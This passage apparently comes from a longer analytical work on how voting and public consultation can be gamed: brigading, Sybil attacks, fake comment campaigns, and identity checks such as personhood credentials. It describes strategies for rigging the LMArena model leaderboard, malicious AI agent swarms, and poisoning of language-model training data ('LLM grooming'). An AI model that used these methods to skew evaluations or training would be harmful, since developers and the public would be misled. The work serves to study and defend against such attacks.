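People already have money at stake in some public ratings of AI. Visitors to LMArena, a website that ranks language models, enter a prompt and vote for the better of two anonymous responses. LMArena uses the Bradley–Terry model to turn these votes into a ranking, which can affect a company's publicity and funding. The votes are about quality rather than values, but the arithmetic is the same as in preference tuning.

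Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues (2026), in *Leaderboard Hacking*, simulated strategic voters on a public set of about 100,000 of the site's votes, covering 55 models. Their simplest strategy was to vote for a favoured model whenever it appeared and otherwise to vote for the worse of the two responses, which lowers the favoured model's rivals. With up to 10,000 added votes, this raised models by as many as 15 places. A slower strategy, which recalculated the ranking to find the best vote each time, raised them by up to 20. A rise of two or three places took fewer than 2,000 votes.

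The voters need to know which anonymous model wrote which response. Fleisig and colleagues could identify models with published parameters more than 80 per cent of the time by calculating which model was most likely to have produced the text. For commercial models, they compared the response with a fresh one from each candidate and were right about 40 to 50 per cent of the time, which was enough for the strategy to work. They ran all of this on recorded votes, so they did not face any checks that the live site might have.

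Supporters can also raise a model's ranking without lying. If the model is unusually good in one language, they can write all their prompts in that language and vote honestly. Someone could influence training in the same way by asking supporters to rate only answers about one subject, and to rate them honestly. As with the hostile ratings in the previous section, the effect would be greatest on subjects that few other users ask about.

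### What counts as brigading

A strategyproof rule protects against false answers but not against extra people. If two newcomers join the five raters and both sincerely want a 10, the ratings become 4, 4, 5, 6, 6, 10 and 10, and the median rises from 5 to 6.

In brigading, real people mobilised from outside join an open process together to swing its result. Euronews (2019) reports that disinformation experts use the word for swarming a community or poll with targeted political messages, and that sites such as Reddit ban it. Checking that every participant is a different person would stop a Sybil attack, in which one actor controls many identities, but it would not stop brigading, because the participants are separate people.

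The line between brigading and campaigning is less clear. Election campaigns also mobilise people who would otherwise stay at home, but they draw on a fixed list of voters, all of whom know there is an election. An open consultation has no such list. Most people have never heard of it, and an organiser can bring in participants from anywhere, including people who only want to help their side. A brigade's legitimacy depends on the tests of entitlement, sincerity and openness described earlier, and some brigades would pass them.

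### How many people it takes

Suppose 10,000 people vote on a proposal and 55 per cent support it. The count is 5,500 to 4,500, so 1,001 additional opponents reverse the result. In general, if n people vote and a share p is on the winning side, the lead is

np − n(1 − p) = n(2p − 1)

and a brigade must be larger than that. Persuading existing voters to switch takes about half as many people, 501 in this case, because each one subtracts a vote from one side and adds it to the other. An organiser may still find it easier to bring in 1,001 people who already agree with him.

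Low turnout makes brigading easier. If the 10,000 voters come from a country of a million adults, the brigade needs only one adult in a thousand. If all million voted and split the same way, the lead would be 100,000 votes, and there would be no non-voters left for the brigade to recruit.

Requiring more than a simple majority protects against unwanted proposals but makes popular ones easier to block. If 80 of 100 voters support a proposal, defeating it takes 61 additional opponents under majority rule, but only 21 if it needs two-thirds support.

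Consultations that let participants write their own statements spread votes thinly. *Polis 2.0*, by Kroner Dale, Narayanan and Megill, describes a consultation on AI in which more than 1,000 Americans cast 87,317 votes on roughly 1,150 statements, or about 76 votes per statement. France's Economic, Social and Environmental Council (CESE), an official advisory assembly, ran an open consultation during the "yellow vest" protests of 2018 and 2019. It drew 31,000 participants, 260,000 votes and 9,000 contributions, or about 29 votes per contribution.

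| Process | Average votes per item | Extra votes to reverse a 55–45 split |
|---|---|---|
| Single vote with 10,000 voters | 10,000 | 1,001 |
| Anthropic's 2023 consultation | 139 | 14 |
| Polis 2.0 consultation on AI | 76 | 8 |
| French consultation | 29 | 3 |

These averages overstate the danger somewhat. Popular items get far more votes than the average, and the people running a consultation mostly act on the popular ones, so a brigade must beat those totals to reach the top of the list. Where software decides which statements each person sees, a brigade's leader also can't send supporters straight to the statement he cares about. Participants in Anthropic's exercise voted on about one statement in seven, so getting 14 extra votes on one statement might take a hundred people. But those people would also vote on many other statements, and the leader could tell them how to vote on those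 too.

The two American consultations in the table were also closed to outsiders, since their organisers recruited the participants. The thin voting would matter much more in a consultation that anyone could join, like the French one.

### Brigades in online polls and Eurovision

The clearest attempts on record targeted online polls. NBC Boston reported that after a Democratic presidential debate in June 2019, users of pro-Trump communities on 4chan and Reddit urged each other to vote for two low-polling candidates, Tulsi Gabbard and Bill de Blasio, in polls about who had won. They repeatedly posted links to polls run by national websites and local newspapers. Mother Jones' *Trolls Tried to Boost Yang and Williamson in Online Polls* (2019) describes a similar campaign after the next debate, on the 4chan board whose users had attacked Tay three years earlier.

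Nobody knows how much difference the brigades made. The Daily Mail called Gabbard the "shock winner" of one poll, but she also had real supporters, and Euronews pointed out that without public data it was impossible to tell how many of her votes came from the brigading campaign. The poll decided nothing, so the newspaper coverage may have mattered more to the organisers than the poll itself.

The Eurovision Song Contest, where viewers pay to vote by call or message, is better documented. In 2025 Israel's entry won the public vote with 297 points and came second overall. Eurovision News Spotlight's *Israeli government agency paid for adverts targeting Eurovision Song Contest public vote* found that the agency had advertised across Google's products and explained how to vote up to 20 times, the limit that year. According to The Journal's *How Israel spent $1m pushing Eurovision votes*, the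 New York Times later found that the Israeli government had spent at least $1 million over two years on promotion linked to the vote.

The campaign reached real viewers, who were entitled to vote. The organisers found no irregularities in the voting, and Eurovision News Spotlight noted that no rule prohibited paid promotion. It is therefore debatable whether this was a brigade or an unusually well-funded campaign. Its effect is also uncertain, because nobody has measured how many votes Israel would have received without it.

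Allowing each person 20 votes made mobilisation far more powerful. In the earlier example, if ordinary voters cast one vote each, 51 opponents who each cast 20 could overturn a lead of 1,000. The organisers halved the limit to 10 for 2026, which would raise the number of opponents needed to 101. BBC's *Eurovision changes rules after Israel voting controversy* reports that they also banned broadcasters and contestants from taking part in campaigns by third parties, including governments.

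Cyprus Mail (2026) reports that, within months of the new rules, the organisers formally warned Israel's broadcaster, KAN, over videos in which its singer told people to "vote 10 times for Israel". The rules allowed each person ten votes, but the organisers objected to an explicit instruction to use them all on one entry. KAN replied that it followed all the rules, and SBS reports that the broadcaster removed the videos.

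### Whether anyone has brigaded Polis

There seems to be no published case of a brigade changing the outcome of a consultation on Polis, the platform Anthropic used in 2023. This is only weak evidence that doing so is hard, because many Polis consultations are not binding and so offer little reward, and organisers who discovered a brigade might prefer not to publicise it. There also seems to be no documented brigade of a formal consultation about an AI system's values. The consultations run by Anthropic and OpenAI were not open to outsiders.

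The Computational Democracy Project, the non-profit that maintains Polis, states in *Gaming Polis* that many ways of gaming the platform would be "trivial to detect in the underlying data". It gives few details, to avoid helping attackers, so outsiders can't check the claim. The methods it mentions deal with networks of automated accounts and targeted attacks, but real people who hold the opinions they express would leave fewer traces.

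It also argues that an influx of people from one camp is "extremely valuable", because the organisers may know less about their views than they think. This is a good argument when the purpose is to map opinion. Polis would show the newcomers as a large group, and the organisers could learn what they want and where they agree with others. The argument is weaker when votes decide which principles a model receives, since the size of the group then affects the result. Scoring statements by support across opposed groups, which a later section covers, is partly a response to this problem.

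### Detecting a brigade and slowing it down

Organisers can look for sudden bursts of participation. If a consultation normally receives about 100 votes an hour, the hourly count will usually vary by chance between 80 and 120. An hour with 500 votes therefore has some other cause, but it is hard to work out what.

The French consultation had a burst of this kind. Two days before it closed, after more than two weeks, CESE's *« Gilets jaunes »* (2019) reported more than 12,000 participants and 120,000 votes. By the close, the totals had passed 31,000 and 260,000, so more than half of the participants and votes arrived in the last few days. A brigade could explain this, but so could the deadline, publicity about the consultation, or the protests, which dominated French news. The later arrivals cast about seven votes each, compared with ten before, which could mean that they came to support one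 proposal or that they were in a hurry.

Browsers also often tell a website which page a visitor came from, so organisers might notice that 800 new participants had all followed a link from one forum. The links that 4chan users posted in 2019 could have left this kind of record. But there is no such record if people copy the address by hand or receive it in a private message, and Mother Jones noted that groups of this kind were already moving to private chats on Discord and Telegram. Checks on links are therefore most likely to catch people who made no effort to hide, such as a charity that put a link in its newsletter.

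Delays make a brigade harder to plan. Three days after its consultation opened, CESE (2018) announced which proposals were ahead, and anyone who disliked them then had more than two weeks to recruit people to oppose them. If organisers keep the totals secret until the end, a campaign can't tell how many people it needs. They could also require people to register some time before they vote, which would discourage anyone who came on impulse. Both measures have drawbacks for honest participants. Seeing what others think is one of the attractions of a consultation, and a waiting period puts off busy people as well as trolls.

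Limiting the number of votes per person helps when a few enthusiasts would otherwise cast most of the votes, as Eurovision's old rule allowed. It does nothing against a thousand people who coordinate and cast one vote each. Limiting how quickly an item can gain votes would only delay such a group, since its members could come back the next day.

A serious problem with these measures is that legitimate mobilisation looks the same as brigading. Members of a trade union or a disability organisation may hear about a consultation from a single email, click the same link on the same evening and vote alike because they have the same interests. People with money, free time and good connections are more likely to find the consultation on their own, at different times, and so look independent. A filter that discarded bursts would therefore favour the people who least need help to be heard. Nobody seems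 to have published a test of how well such filters distinguish a brigade from an honest campaign, or from readers who arrive through a popular newspaper article.

Asking campaigns to disclose themselves is fairer because it doesn't require guessing people's motives from their clicks. Organisers could require anyone who mobilises participants to register the campaign and say who paid for it. They could then publish the results with and without the campaign's members. In the example with 10,000 voters, support would be 55 per cent without the campaign's 1,001 members and just under 50 per cent with them. Readers could see that the outcome depended on one organisation, and the organisers could ask whether its members knew something the others had missed.

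Rules about campaigns also need clear limits. The revised Eurovision rules, as quoted by The Journal, discourage "disproportionate promotion campaigns" by governments, but a campaigner can't easily tell in advance what would count as disproportionate. A spending limit or a ban on particular sponsors would be easier to follow and enforce.

Disclosure will fail if it mainly hurts those who comply. A campaign that registers its members and then sees their votes discounted has a good reason to organise through private messages next time, while one that hid from the start loses nothing. Organisers can avoid this by counting the votes of eligible disclosed members in full and penalising only campaigns that conceal themselves.

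## Sybil attacks by one actor posing as many

Someone who can open several accounts can act like a brigade without having to recruit real people. The median rule is strategyproof only while each person has one report. In the earlier example, with honest ratings of 4, 4, 5, 6 and 6, it gave the last person no reason to exaggerate. But if she opens three more accounts and reports 10 from each, the ratings become 4, 4, 5, 6, 6, 10, 10 and 10, and the median rises from 5 to 6, the value she wanted.

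She could also be less conspicuous by having two extra accounts each report 6. The median would still rise to 6, and the accounts would look like moderate participants.

In a Sybil attack like this one, the extra accounts move the median just as a brigade's members would. But unlike those members, the accounts don't belong to separate people whose opinions the organisers could reasonably count, so they fail the test of honest identity whatever they report.

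### Douceur's argument

The name comes from *The Sybil Attack*, a 2002 paper by Douceur, a Microsoft researcher, about peer-to-peer networks, in which strangers' computers store files or do calculations for one another. Such a network often gives the same job to several machines in case one is hostile, but this fails if a single machine is posing as all of them.

Douceur distinguishes an entity, such as a machine, from an identity, the name it presents to others. An observer on a network receives only messages, so it has to work out how many entities are behind the identities it sees. It can rely on a trusted authority, test the identities itself, or accept new identities that already admitted ones vouch for. Douceur argues that without a trusted authority, neither of the other methods works in a large system.

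Two identities can prove directly that they are distinct only by doing something that one entity could not do alone. For example, an observer can send each identity a different puzzle with a short deadline. In Douceur's version, the observer picks a random number y, and the identity must find x and z such that a scrambling function applied to x, y and z gives a result ending in n zeros. The identity can find them only by trial and error, which takes about 2^(n−1) attempts, or half a million if n is 20, while the observer can check the answer by applying the function once.

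Requiring each participant to solve a computational puzzle limits an attacker but does not stop him. An attacker with ρ times the computing power of the weakest legitimate participant can present ρ identities. If the puzzle is easy enough for an old phone, a server a thousand times faster can pass as a thousand phones, and a harder puzzle would exclude the phone's owner first. The organizer must also test everyone at once. Otherwise the attacker can solve the puzzles one after another and collect as many identities as he likes. An online consultation that stays open for two weeks has this weakness if it tests people as they arrive.

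Vouching has similar problems. If a newcomer needs q existing members to vouch for them, an attacker who controls q identities can use those to vouch for an unlimited number of others. Even if every existing member is honest, an attacker with one weak machine can show a different name to each group of q members, unless all the members test newcomers at the same time. With 10,000 members and five vouchers per newcomer, the attacker could gain 2,000 identities.

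Douceur proves these limits in a simplified model that favours the defender, for instance by assuming that every message arrives. He also judges that nobody can meet the necessary conditions in practice in large networks, where resources are unequal and simultaneous testing is unrealistic. This judgement seems at least as sound for people, who differ widely in money, equipment and free time.

An organization can act as the authority without being a government or calling itself an authority. Douceur mentions systems that identify machines by their internet addresses, and so depend on the body that allocates addresses. He warns that a change made elsewhere for unrelated reasons can remove this protection. A consultation that allows one account per email address similarly relies on email providers, many of which give out addresses freely. Anthropic's 2023 consultation relied on a survey company,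 but paid panels also have fake respondents.

### Voting rules that ignore extra accounts

Organisers might instead look for a voting rule under which extra accounts are useless. Theorists call a rule false-name-proof if nobody can get a better result by voting under more than one name. In 2008 the computer scientist Vincent Conitzer showed that such rules can do very little if they must also never make anyone worse off for taking part.

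The proof for two options, A and B, is short. Let p(a, b) be the probability that A wins when a accounts vote for A and b vote for B.

1. If a is at least 1, then p(a + 1, b) cannot be greater than p(a, b). Otherwise, one of A's supporters would open another account.
2. It cannot be smaller either, or a real additional supporter of A would do better to stay at home.
3. So p(a + 1, b) equals p(a, b), and by the same argument extra votes for B make no difference.
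4. Once each option has one vote, the probability is therefore the same whatever the totals. If the rule treats A and B alike, it must be one half.

The rule can thus respond to unanimity but not to a majority, and even a vote of a thousand to one leads to a coin toss. Conitzer proved that such rules are no more responsive with three or more options, provided they treat the options alike. The most responsive of them picks two options at random, chooses one if every voter prefers it to the other, and otherwise tosses a coin between the two.

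Organisers can do more when participants rate on a single scale, because they can name a default in advance. They keep the default unless all the ratings fall on the same side of it, and then they adopt the closest rating. With a default of 5, the ratings 4, 4, 5, 6 and 6 give 5, and adding a million fake accounts that report 10 would not change the result. A million real people reporting 10 would not change it either, as long as one participant reported 5 or less, so whoever sets the default largely determines the result.

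These results assume that extra accounts are free. Liad Wagman and Conitzer later studied votes that carry a cost. For choices between two options, they found a rule that protects against individuals who open extra accounts and becomes almost certain to choose the majority's favourite as the number of voters grows. A rule that also resists groups who share the cost follows the majority much less reliably. So organisers who want the majority to decide have to make each extra account costly, or rely on someone who can check that participants are distinct.

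### Rigging votes on Chatbot Arena

Public rankings of language models give some idea of how much influence extra votes can have. In 2025, two research teams studied LMArena, then called Chatbot Arena, where visitors choose between two anonymous responses.

Rui Min, Tianyu Pang and colleagues first considered an attacker who votes only when his favoured model appears. The site had more than 190 models and showed two at a time, so any one model appeared in about 1 per cent of comparisons. Casting 500 useful votes would take some 50,000 comparisons. The researchers then also used votes between other models, which can help the favourite because the ranking fits all the models' scores together. For example, a vote against the model just above the favourite may be enough to let it overtake. In tests on about 1.7 million recorded votes, adding a few hundred votes could improve a model's rank.

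Yangsibo Huang, Milad Nasr and colleagues used a simulated copy of the site. They could tell which model had written a response more than 95 per cent of the time, and needed roughly a thousand votes to alter the leaderboard. The simulation by Fleisig and colleagues in the previous section gave a similar figure. All three teams worked offline, so they measured how sensitive the ranking was to bad votes but could not test how many the live site would have accepted.

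Huang and Nasr's team also worked with the site's developers on defences. The site already had protection against bots, limits on how fast anyone could vote, and a way to detect malicious users. The developers were adding logins and more tests to tell humans from bots. The researchers estimated that these measures would make an attack substantially more expensive. Min and Pang's team also tried several defences and concluded that the problem needed more work.

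Malicious users are much harder to detect if each has many accounts. Suppose ordinary voters choose a certain model in half of its comparisons. The chance that one of them would choose it 20 times out of 20 is about one in a million. But if an attacker spreads those 20 votes over four accounts, each account chooses the model five times out of five, which one ordinary voter in 32 would do by chance. The site could not remove every such account without removing many honest voters. At five votes per account, a thousand votes would need 200 accounts, so the cost of the attack depends largely on the price of an account.

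### Fake comments on net neutrality

The largest documented case of one actor posing as many took place in a US government consultation in 2017. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) was considering whether to repeal its net neutrality rules, which stopped internet providers from blocking or slowing websites or charging companies more for faster delivery. It received more than 22 million comments, and New York's Attorney General, Letitia James, reported in 2021 that nearly 18 million were fake.

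| Source of the fake comments | Number | Position on repeal |
|---|---|---|
| Campaign funded by the broadband industry | 8.5 million | For |
| A 19-year-old student in California | 7.7 million | Against |
| Unknown | 1.6 million | Against |

Broadband for America, whose members include AT&T and Comcast, sponsored the industry campaign, which cost $4.2 million, or about 49 cents per fake comment. According to Axios' *Investigation shows paid campaign flooded FCC with fake comments* (2021), the group hired six lead generators, companies that collect consumers' details for marketing. These companies were supposed to recruit supporters with prizes such as gift cards, but they made up the responses and attached real people's names.

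According to Arbel (2021), in *New York Attorney General*, the lead generators copied names and addresses they had already collected and claimed that those people had agreed to join the campaign. One company used details stolen in a data breach and posted online. The campaign also sent half a million fake letters to Congress. The student on the other side used automated software and false names, so he didn't need contractors.

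Three of the lead generators agreed to pay $4.4 million. Route Fifty's *3 Companies Settle Over Millions of Fake Comments* (2021) attributes more than 5.3 million fake comments to them, so the penalty was about 83 cents per comment. The Attorney General found no evidence that the broadband companies had "direct knowledge of fraud", so she concluded that they had not broken New York law, but she criticised the campaign's organisers for ignoring warning signs and hiding the industry's role. Because the sponsors had hired contractors, they benefited from the fake comments without being legally liable for them.

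The FCC repealed the rules, but nobody has shown that the fake comments changed its decision. 9.3 million of them opposed repeal and 8.5 million supported it, so if the commission had simply counted comments, the fakes would not have pushed it towards repeal. Arbel reports that, according to the campaign's internal documents, the organisers wanted to give the FCC's chairman, Ajit Pai, "volume and intellectual cover" for the repeal, which implies that they thought he already favoured it. If so, the fake comments were meant more to make the decision look popular than to bring it about.

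Marcum and Paine (2026), in *How Many Comments is a Lot?*, point out that US law does not require agencies to consider how many public comments they receive. Agencies focus on the distinct arguments, so a million copies of one letter should count for no more than a single copy. Focusing on arguments gives some protection against Sybil attacks to any consultation that asks for reasons, including one about an AI system's values, but not to one where the totals decide which principles a developer adopts.

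Totals can still affect how the press and politicians see a proposal, and until recently an attacker could raise them without inventing any commenters. *GSA Closed the Comment Count Loophole on Regulations.gov* (Marcum and Haddad, 2026) describes a fault in the US government's main website for comments. Anyone who attached a file could answer a question about how many people it represented, with any number up to 999,999, and the site added that number to its public count. Marcum and Haddad tried this on one consultation, and by the next day the count had risen from 310 to over a million. In another consultation, reporters cited 500,000 comments when the true number was about 164,000. That gap may not have come from an attack, since the question allowed for files with comments from many people. The government removed the question in September 2026.

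### Disputed comment campaigns in 2025 and 2026

In *AIs and Fake Comments*, Schneier (2021) argued that investigators had caught the fake net neutrality comments because they were crude, and predicted that AI would produce convincing comments in bulk. AI-written campaigns have since been reported, but the best-known reports do not firmly establish that AI wrote the comments.

In June 2025 the board of Southern California's air pollution agency voted 7–5 against fees on new gas furnaces and water heaters. The board had received more than 20,000 emails opposing the fees, while an agenda item usually attracts a handful of comments. The Los Angeles Times article *Southern California air board rejected pollution rules after flood of comments* (2026) traced the emails to CiviClick, which advertises an "AI-powered" platform for political campaigns. After the article appeared, the company's chief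 executive said that AI had not written the letters in this campaign, though other clients were using the tool. He would not explain how the company had produced the letters or found the people whose names were on them.

It is also unclear how many of the letters were fake. The agency contacted a small sample of the supposed senders. Five replied, and three of them knew nothing about the letters. The chief executive suggested they had forgotten. Even if the five were a random sample, the true share who knew nothing could be anywhere from about 15 to 95 per cent. CiviClick said it had approached more than half a million people, so only about 4 per cent of them needed to agree to produce 20,000 real letters. If most of the supposed senders did agree, this was largely an ordinary campaign that made writing to the board very easy.

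People inside the agency thought the emails had almost certainly influenced the vote. The result would have been reversed if two members had changed sides. But nearly 40 local governments and almost 100 business and community groups also opposed the fees, according to the consultant who ran the campaign. The available evidence is not enough to separate their influence from that of the emails.

A campaign on a similar rule in the San Francisco area used another platform, Speak4, which advertises custom letters written with AI. Ten people told the San Francisco Chronicle that they had not written the letters sent in their names. The business group behind that campaign also denied using AI. The ten denials are good evidence that the letters used false identities, but they do not show who or what wrote the text.

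Older methods, such as comment templates, are still in use. In 2026 the US Labor Department sought public comment on a rule to make it easier to put private equity and cryptocurrency into 401(k) retirement plans. The Paypers' *401(k) rule comments draw congressional probe call* reports that about 12,000 of the 47,000 comments appeared coordinated. All of these supported the rule and followed one of five templates. According to The Daily Beast's *Trump Busted Getting a Boost From Dead People*, their line breaks matched, and almost the same number arrived each day for a week. At least two used the names of people who had died. Bloomberg, which first reported the pattern, could detect it because the text was repetitive, and nobody appears to have attributed the comments to a language model.

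California's legislature passed Senate Bill 1159 in August 2026 in response to the air-quality campaigns. The Los Angeles Times' *California lawmakers crack down on AI used in public comment* (2026) explains that the bill bans knowingly using AI to pretend that a real person has contacted a government agency. Under the bill, agencies also need not treat messages from bots as if people had sent them. A resident may still use a chatbot to improve her own letter, which is sensible because the harm comes from the false identity. But the ban as described would not cover someone who pasted dead people's names into a template without using AI, and agencies would still have to work out which letters were false.

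### What language-model agents change

Sheer volume was already cheap before modern language models, as the student's 7.7 million comments showed. The newer danger is that false participants may no longer resemble one another. Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*, a policy article in the journal Science, define a malicious swarm as a set of AI-controlled agents that can

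- keep lasting identities and memories,
- pursue shared aims while varying their tone and content,
- adapt as people respond,
- run with little human supervision, and
- work across several platforms.

Earlier networks of false accounts mostly repeated the same material on a schedule, and investigators found them by looking for accounts that behaved too similarly to be independent. An agent can write in its own style, use local slang and post at irregular times, which removes much of that evidence. In the 401(k) case, a language model could have turned five templates into 12,000 different letters, spread over weeks. The letters would still have carried the names of people who had not written them, some of them dead, so checking with the named people would still work, provided that enough of them replied.

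Agents with lasting identities would also weaken defences that rely on an account's history. A program could easily build up the good record needed to get past a filter like BlenderBot's, which a person would find tedious. Agents could also register for a consultation months ahead and vote on everything, so a waiting period that deters impulsive trolls would do little to stop them. These are inferences from how the defences work, and there seems to be no published test of such agents against a consultation about an AI system's values.

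Schroeder and colleagues distinguish observed effects from expected ones. Language models have shifted firmly held beliefs in laboratory studies, and deepfakes appeared in the 2024 election campaigns in Taiwan, India, Indonesia and the United States. They present the larger harms only as possibilities. One operator could run thousands of personas, test millions of small variations in wording, and create a false impression that most people agree. They also cite evidence that large numbers of false accounts may achieve little. In Russia's 2016 campaign on Twitter, 1 per cent of users saw 70 per cent of the material, and researchers detected no effect on opinions or turnout.

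That reassuring result concerns persuasion, but a Sybil attack on a vote does not need to persuade anyone. In the median example, a false account succeeds as soon as the organisers count its vote. An attack on a consultation could therefore work with agents much less sophisticated than those the article describes, as long as they could register and cast plausible votes.

A swarm could also influence a model without entering a consultation. Models learn partly from text on the web, so an operator can publish the same claims under many names and wait for developers to collect them. Schroeder and colleagues call this "LLM (large language model) grooming". They point to the pro-Kremlin Pravda network, which copies articles across hundreds of websites that few people read and so appears to be aimed at the programs that gather training data. This is good evidence that somebody is trying to influence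 models, but it does not show how far the network has changed any model's values. A political slant is probably harder to plant than the backdoors that Souly and colleagues tested, because it has to compete with all the other training text on the subject.

Detection will also produce false alarms. Real supporters often act in bursts, as earlier cases showed, and Schroeder and colleagues expect attackers to train swarms to imitate those patterns. They add that people may falsely accuse real opponents of being bots to discredit them. People who are short of time or writing in a second language may have good reason to let an AI draft their comments. If organisers discarded everything that looked machine-written, they would exclude these comments along with the swarm's, and an attacker could still pay people to retype his text.

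## Verifying that participants are real and distinct people

A Sybil attack fails if organisers can tell that a thousand accounts belong to one person. Douceur argued that strangers on a large network cannot establish this among themselves, so organisers need an outside authority or a test that takes substantial resources to pass. They also have to decide which of four properties to check, because "verifying identity" can mean any of them.

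| Property | Meaning | Attack it blocks |
|---|---|---|
| Human | A person, not a program, controls the account | Accounts run entirely by software |
| Distinct | That person has no other account in the process | Sybil attacks |
| Eligible | The person belongs to the group the organisers set out to hear | Entry by outsiders |
| Identifiable | The organisers know who the person is | Taking part under someone else's name |

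The organisers of most consultations need to know that participants are human, distinct and eligible. Someone with 50 email accounts is human but should count as only one participant, and a foreign lobbyist with one account may not be eligible. Organisers don't usually need names, and asking for them may make people less candid. Names are also of little use unless organisers check that they belong to the people using them. The fake comments on net neutrality had names attached, and many of the names were real.

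No combination of these checks stops brigading by real, eligible people, because those people are who they claim to be. The checks also don't stop capture, because someone who controls the rules doesn't need fake voters.

### Accounts, payments and vouching

The weakest checks look for signs that a human is present. The best known are CAPTCHAs, puzzles that ask visitors to read distorted letters or pick out pictures. Adler, Hitzig and colleagues (2024), in *Personhood credentials*, note that scripts can send these puzzles to human workers for a fraction of a cent each, and that AI systems increasingly solve them directly. Even a CAPTCHA that no machine could solve would show only that a human was briefly present, and the same person could solve hundreds of them.

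Email addresses and phone numbers are slightly better evidence that participants are distinct, because getting another one takes some effort. X requires a unique phone number from people who write its Community Notes, partly to limit false accounts. But people can rent virtual numbers online. Adler and colleagues cite an estimate that the underground trade in registering accounts was worth between $4.8 million and $128.1 million a year in 2022. That estimate is too imprecise to establish the size of the trade, but attackers can evidently pay others to open accounts for them.

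Charging for each account makes the attacker's cost more predictable. A $1 fee adds $1,001 to the cost of 1,001 votes. A lobby would hardly notice that amount, but the fee could deter participants with little money. Some sites ask for a credit card without charging it, but attackers can get around this with virtual cards, and people without cards cannot take part.

In a vouching system, the organisers start with a few members they trust and admit a newcomer when enough members who know her confirm that she is real. Vouches are good evidence that somebody exists but weaker evidence that she has only one account. A woman whose colleagues know her by one name and whose chess club knows her by another could collect honest vouches from both groups. The system can look for patterns of connections that resemble those of known cheats, but Adler and colleagues expect this to produce errors and suggest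 adding another check, such as a biometric one. Proof of Humanity, which asks existing members to vouch for newcomers, had only about 17,000 members in 2022.

### Government documents

An official document is stronger evidence because governments have already done much to tell people apart. Its strength depends on how the organisers check it. Many websites ask for a photograph of the user holding a driving licence, but AI tools can fake such photographs, and criminals can buy real ones of people holding their passports. Many modern passports contain a chip with data that the issuing state has digitally signed, so a phone can read the chip and confirm that the data are authentic. If the organisers require this check, an attacker needs a real passport for every account.

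Passports don't guarantee one account per person either, because some people hold passports from two countries. They also reveal far more than the organisers need. A consultation that tried to prevent vote fraud by storing a copy of every participant's passport with their opinions on religion would create a new danger for participants.

### World ID and iris scans

Biometric enrolment relies on body measurements instead of documents. World ID is the largest system built specifically to prove that each user is a real and distinct person. Tools for Humanity, a company co-founded by OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman, helped develop it. A device called the Orb scans a person's irises and turns the result into a code. According to the company's account in Biometric Update's *World ID, Dock deconstruct decentralized identity model for age of bots*, the system splits the code among several computers,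 which together check whether it has been enrolled before. If it hasn't, the person receives a credential that lets her prove she is enrolled without revealing which enrolled person she is.

This is harder than unlocking a phone with a face, because the system has to compare each newcomer with everybody already enrolled. Suppose two different people's codes match by mistake once in a billion comparisons. With 18 million people enrolled, the system would wrongly turn away about 1.8 per cent of newcomers, and that share would grow as more people enrolled. Requiring a closer match would admit more honest newcomers but also more people enrolling twice.

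World ID had 18 million iris-verified users in April 2026, who had used their credentials 150 million times, according to a company executive quoted in Biometric Update's *World ID makes case for enterprise-scale authentication, but some aren’t buying it*. That is about one person in 450 worldwide. Fortune (2025) reported about 13 million users in June 2025.

Biometric Update lists Spain, Germany, Brazil, Hong Kong, Portugal, Kenya and South Korea as places that have banned World or taken enforcement action against it, without separating bans from milder measures. Colombia has gone furthest in rejecting the system's privacy argument. ENTER.CO's *SIC confirma el cierre de World Foundation en Colombia* reports that the country's data regulator has made the closure of World's biometric operations there final and ordered World to delete the iris codes. The companies had argued that the codes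 were no longer personal data once the system had encrypted and split them, but the regulator replied that they remained personal data as long as the system could still identify someone. It also found that offering cryptocurrency for a scan could mean that consent was not fully free, a concern that could also apply to organisers who pay participants to enrol.

The company is now concentrating on business customers. *The New World ID* (Worldcoin Foundation, 2026) names Docusign, Okta, Tinder, Vercel and Zoom as partners, and *World brings biometric proof of human to banking and AI agents* (Singal, 2026) describes an October launch aimed at banks. In June 2026, after layoffs, the company planned to cut back in most of its markets and focus on the United States, Britain, Germany, Japan and South Korea (Biometric Update, *World shifts from crypto identity experiment to enterprise proof-of-humanity*).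 Someone organising a worldwide consultation could not assume that participants in most countries could find an Orb or use one legally.

### How a personhood credential works

A personhood credential digitally proves that its holder is a real person without revealing who they are. Adler and colleagues require that an issuer give each person at most one credential, and that nobody be able to trace or link its uses, even if the issuer and websites pool their records. The issuer still has to tell people apart at enrolment, by passport, iris scan or some other means, so a credential is only as reliable as that check. The second requirement is meant to keep the check separate from what the person later does with the credential.

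With a passport as the starting point, it could work as follows.

1. The applicant shows her passport to the issuer, which makes sure that nobody has used that passport number before and marks it as used.
2. Her phone creates a pair of linked numbers, a private key that she keeps secret and a public key. The issuer adds the public key to its list of valid keys without recording whose it is.
3. When she joins a consultation, her phone proves that it holds the private key for some public key on the list. It does this with a zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic method of showing that a statement is true while revealing nothing else, so the organisers don't learn which key is hers.
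4. Her phone also calculates a number called a nullifier from her private key and the name of the consultation, and proves that it did the calculation correctly.
5. The organisers look for the nullifier among those they have stored. If it is new, they store it and let her in. If they already have it, they refuse her.

If k is the private key, c the name of the consultation and H a scrambling function that nobody can reverse, the nullifier is

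n = H(k, c)

The same k and c always give the same n, so a second attempt to join fails. Another consultation has a different c and receives an unrelated number, so the two sets of organisers cannot tell that the same woman took part in both. The issuer knows that she enrolled, but not where she has used the credential. If it recorded when each key joined the list, it could match keys to passports, but it still couldn't match them to nullifiers.

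The nullifier also acts as a pseudonym within one consultation. Polis, for example, has to link each participant's votes to place her on its map of opinion, and the nullifier allows this without a name. She could still reveal her identity through what she writes, or be identified by ordinary web tracking, which the credential does not prevent.

The credential proves that a participant is human and distinct, but not that she is eligible to take part. She could add a second proof of the same kind that shows, for instance, that she is over 18 or lives in a certain country, without revealing anything else about her.

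When someone loses the phone that holds their key, an issuer that has kept no record of whose key is whose cannot tell which one to cancel. If it issues a replacement, the holder may have two valid keys and two votes. Short expiry dates limit how long the old key stays valid, but if a holder's credential expires halfway through a consultation and the new one has a new key, her nullifier changes and she can vote again. Organisers could avoid this by accepting only keys that were on the list on a fixed date.

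Adler and colleagues also want several issuers, so that nobody depends on a single one. Each issuer would give a person only one credential, but someone who enrolled with five issuers might get five votes in a consultation that accepted them all. In that case, 201 people could cast more than 1,000 votes. Accepting only one issuer prevents this but excludes everyone who can't or won't enrol with it.

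Parts of such a system already exist. The government of British Columbia issues a similar credential, and developers have built prototypes that turn passports into private proofs. By the end of 2026, every European Union country must offer its citizens a digital identity wallet, which could carry such credentials if its design prevents linking. No one seems to have published a trial of personhood credentials in a consultation about an AI system's values.

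### What a verified vote costs to buy

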